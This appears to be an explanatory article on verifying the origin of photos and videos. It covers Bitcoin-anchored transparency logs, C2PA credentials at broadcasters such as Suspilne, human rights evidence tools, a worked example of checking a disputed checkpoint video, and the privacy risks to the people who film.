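In SCITT, the transparency service records when it added each statement, so the same company controls the log and its clock. The consistency proofs compare the log only with itself. Fassbender's draft addresses this gap by having the service get a hash of each statement anchored in Bitcoin. In its example, an AI laboratory logs a model and its safety evaluations, and a regulator asks for proof that the entries weren't backdated. The regulator can check that each statement existed by a particular Bitcoin block without relying on the laboratory, the service or the company that did the anchoring.

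The draft recommends waiting until the chain is six blocks long from that block, roughly an hour, before treating the record as anchored. The proof identifies the exact block but only the approximate time, because miners set their own blocks' times within limits.

The draft is a work in progress by Fassbender, who runs an anchoring service, so it is evidence of what is possible, not of established practice. Fassbender acknowledges that neither of their two services yet checks for the six blocks, and that their published checking program gets its Bitcoin data from a single website, which is insufficient under the draft's rules. An independent developer has built a version that makes the six-block check.

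### Checks that people have to keep making

Logs, stamps and revocations help only if checking programs look them up, which public tools failed to do after Nikon revoked its certificates.

Someone also has to keep the original files, and archives need money to store and rehash them for decades. To collect anything published online, archives also need publishers to allow their crawlers.

小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, reported on a meeting about provenance that Asian and Pacific broadcasters held in Tokyo on 13 October. The columnist's main point is that people once expected signatures to help expose fakes, whereas the practical task is now to sign what is real. The article lists five steps for a broadcaster:

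1. Sign footage when the camera records it.
2. Use the organisation's own identity to sign.
3. Check what the publishing system keeps and what it discards.
4. Require support for the standard when buying equipment.
5. Measure how many credentials survive the whole process.

小寺 describes the ideal as "glass to glass", with credentials carried from the camera's lens to the viewer's screen, and thinks it is a long way off. Sony released the first video camera that could sign its footage in 2025, and Adobe Premiere can handle credentials, but specialist news-editing programs can't. The servers and encoders between the editing suite and the transmitter also need to support credentials. Common standards for the rest of the chain are still being planned. Priestley (2026), in *SMPTE publishes engineering report on content authenticity*, reported in November that SMPTE, a standards body for film and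 television, had set out requirements and recommendations that might lead to such standards.

### Starling Lab and the human rights groups

Starling Lab's system for investigators, also called Authenticated Attributes, keeps facts about a file separate from the file. The file's hash serves as its name, so two organisations discussing a video can confirm that they have the same file. Each fact, such as a place or a date, is a separate statement that somebody signs and timestamps. Participants copy the statements between their computers, so no single database holds them all.

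If one group says a video was filmed in a market square and another says it was filmed in the next town, the system keeps both statements and shows who made each. An ordinary catalogue has one field for the location, so the latest entry replaces the earlier one. Starling Lab says the statements "cannot be faked", which is too strong. Outsiders can't alter a signed statement, but an investigator can sign a wrong location, by mistake or deliberately.

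Human rights groups have built tools for collecting footage. The free app ProofMode lets any journalist with a suitable phone record evidence of a picture's origin. eyeWitness to Atrocities, which the International Bar Association launched in 2015, is stricter. Users have to film inside the app, which hashes the file, records the time and place, and sends the file to a store that the organisation guards. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo convicted two militia commanders after seeing photographs taken with the app.

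Groups such as the Syrian Archive copy videos that witnesses have already posted on social media and hash each copy, partly because platforms delete footage of violence. Their evidence starts on the day of copying, so it can't show what happened to a video before that. But if a platform deletes the video, the archive's copy may be the only one left when a prosecutor asks for it.

Some of this work concerns the past. According to Poynter, historians have secured the testimonies of 60,000 genocide survivors. These testimonies are among the records most likely to be falsely called forgeries, and most of the people who could answer such claims will not be alive in 30 years.

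### Ukraine's public broadcaster

The October article from Tokyo drew partly on the case of Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, which began testing Content Credentials on photographs in July 2026. Readers of its website can click a "cr" mark on a picture to see where it came from and how it was edited.

Suspilne uses two kinds of certificate. One signs a picture's origin and edits under the C2PA standard. The other identifies Suspilne as the publisher, which the core standard doesn't do, and follows an extension from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group. A reader who trusts the judgement of Suspilne's journalists then needs the credential only to confirm that the picture is theirs.

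The project depended on outside help. According to Suspilne, the certificate issuer SSL.com provided the certificates free, and BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two signing cameras and subscriptions to the services that transfer and process the pictures. CEETV's *BBC* (2026) reports that the British Foreign Office supported the charity's funding. BBC engineers helped fit the system into the newsroom.

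One Suspilne executive announced that audiences could now quickly distinguish its original content, including archive material, from synthetic content. That was premature, because the test covered only photographs, and audio and video had yet to be added. It also used only two cameras, which can photograph very little of a war. Archive material is harder to authenticate because Suspilne holds recordings from the 1920s onwards, and a signature from 2026 can't show how old a film is.

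### A video from a checkpoint

In an invented example, a woman films soldiers dragging a man out of his car at a checkpoint on 3 March 2026. Her five-year-old phone doesn't sign its videos. That evening she sends the original file to a human rights group, which hashes it, gets a signed timestamp token and a Bitcoin timestamp, logs the hash and stores copies in two countries. On 10 March the army says the video is AI-made.

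| Question | Check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has anyone altered the file since the group received it? | Compare its hash with the log | No |
| Did the file exist by 3 March? | Either timestamp | Yes, within hours |
| Is it old footage with a new caption? | Search for earlier copies; look for dated details | Probably not: it shows a poster that went up on 1 March |
| Is this the place claimed? | Compare the buildings with satellite images | Yes, or someone copied them carefully |
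| Did a camera record the scene? | The woman's phone and account; other people's videos | Probably: a lorry driver filmed the same moment from behind |
| Why did the soldiers stop him, and what happened before the recording began? | None | Unknown |

The first two answers are the firmest, but neither refutes the army's claim, because someone could have generated the whole video on 2 March. The poster helps less than it seems to, because an editor could have added it to older footage.

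The lorry driver's video is the strongest evidence against the army's claim. A forger would have had to make two videos that match in every movement from opposite sides, and get them to separate people before either was published. The argument is weaker if the group received the driver's video only after publishing the woman's, because a forger could have used the published video to make the other. Timestamps on both files would help show whether they existed independently before publication.

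Investigators should check the sound separately, because a video may combine real pictures with a fake soundtrack, as human rights practitioners warned in Just Security, a law and policy site. If a soldier appears to give an order in the woman's video, the driver's recording might confirm the words, or the lorry's engine might have drowned them out.

A newer phone could have added a Content Credential, which would be direct evidence that a camera had recorded the scene, unless the phone had filmed a screen. The group would need to make sure that the credential didn't identify the woman.

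None of these checks shows whether the man was a wanted suspect or who gave the soldiers their orders. They also don't guarantee that the public will believe the video, because the army can keep repeating its claim and people who want to accept it won't read a Bitcoin proof.

### Who bears the cost

The woman at the checkpoint takes most of the risk. Rose notes that revealing a phone's serial number could endanger a whistleblower, and wants people to be able to choose what they share. A permanent log makes a wrong choice harder to undo, because nobody can remove a name from it unnoticed.

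Publishing only a video's hash can still expose the person who shared it. If soldiers seized her phone and found the video, they could hash it and search the log to see whether she had passed it on. Fassbender's draft has an option that combines each hash with a random number before anchoring it, so someone with only the file can't find its entry in Bitcoin. This doesn't help if a log also lists the plain hash. If a group signs the log entry instead of her, her name stays out of it, but everyone else has to trust the group about where the video came from.

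Most pictures still have no record of origin. Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026) reported on 31,734 results from a public image checker run by the Japanese company Uravation. Only 5.8% of the images had C2PA data, and 87.3% had no record of generation, capture or editing. People choose which pictures to check, so these shares don't describe the whole internet. Records are worth having because a check based on appearance can miss AI-made images. Among images whose own records showed that AI had generated them, only 39.9% had an appearance score of 70 or higher, the checker's threshold for a likely fake.

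Rose expects that once provenance data becomes normal, its absence "will warn audiences to be skeptical". Such skepticism would be reasonable for Suspilne's website if the broadcaster signed every photograph, but it would give the army a technical-sounding argument against the woman at the checkpoint.

Broadcasters have noticed the problem. The UN Internet Governance Forum's *Inclusion of the Global Majority in C2PA Technology* (2025) listed as speakers the head of Suspilne, the editor of the Tanzanian news outlet The Chanzo, and BBC staff. Free apps help people who have a recent phone, and a group that timestamps files on arrival can give everyone else part of the same protection. Neither helps people without a recent phone who don't know such a group exists, or anyone who can't get a connection until weeks later.

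A digital seal added now can't show that an old video is authentic, so a family with a 2012 phone video of a shelling has to rely on other evidence. DW, the German international broadcaster, treats digital seals as one answer to manipulated media, alongside forensic verification and teaching people to read media critically. Only verification and media education can help the family. Investigators would have to compare the street with old satellite images, look for neighbours' recordings and question the person who filmed it, as they did before cameras could sign their pictures.
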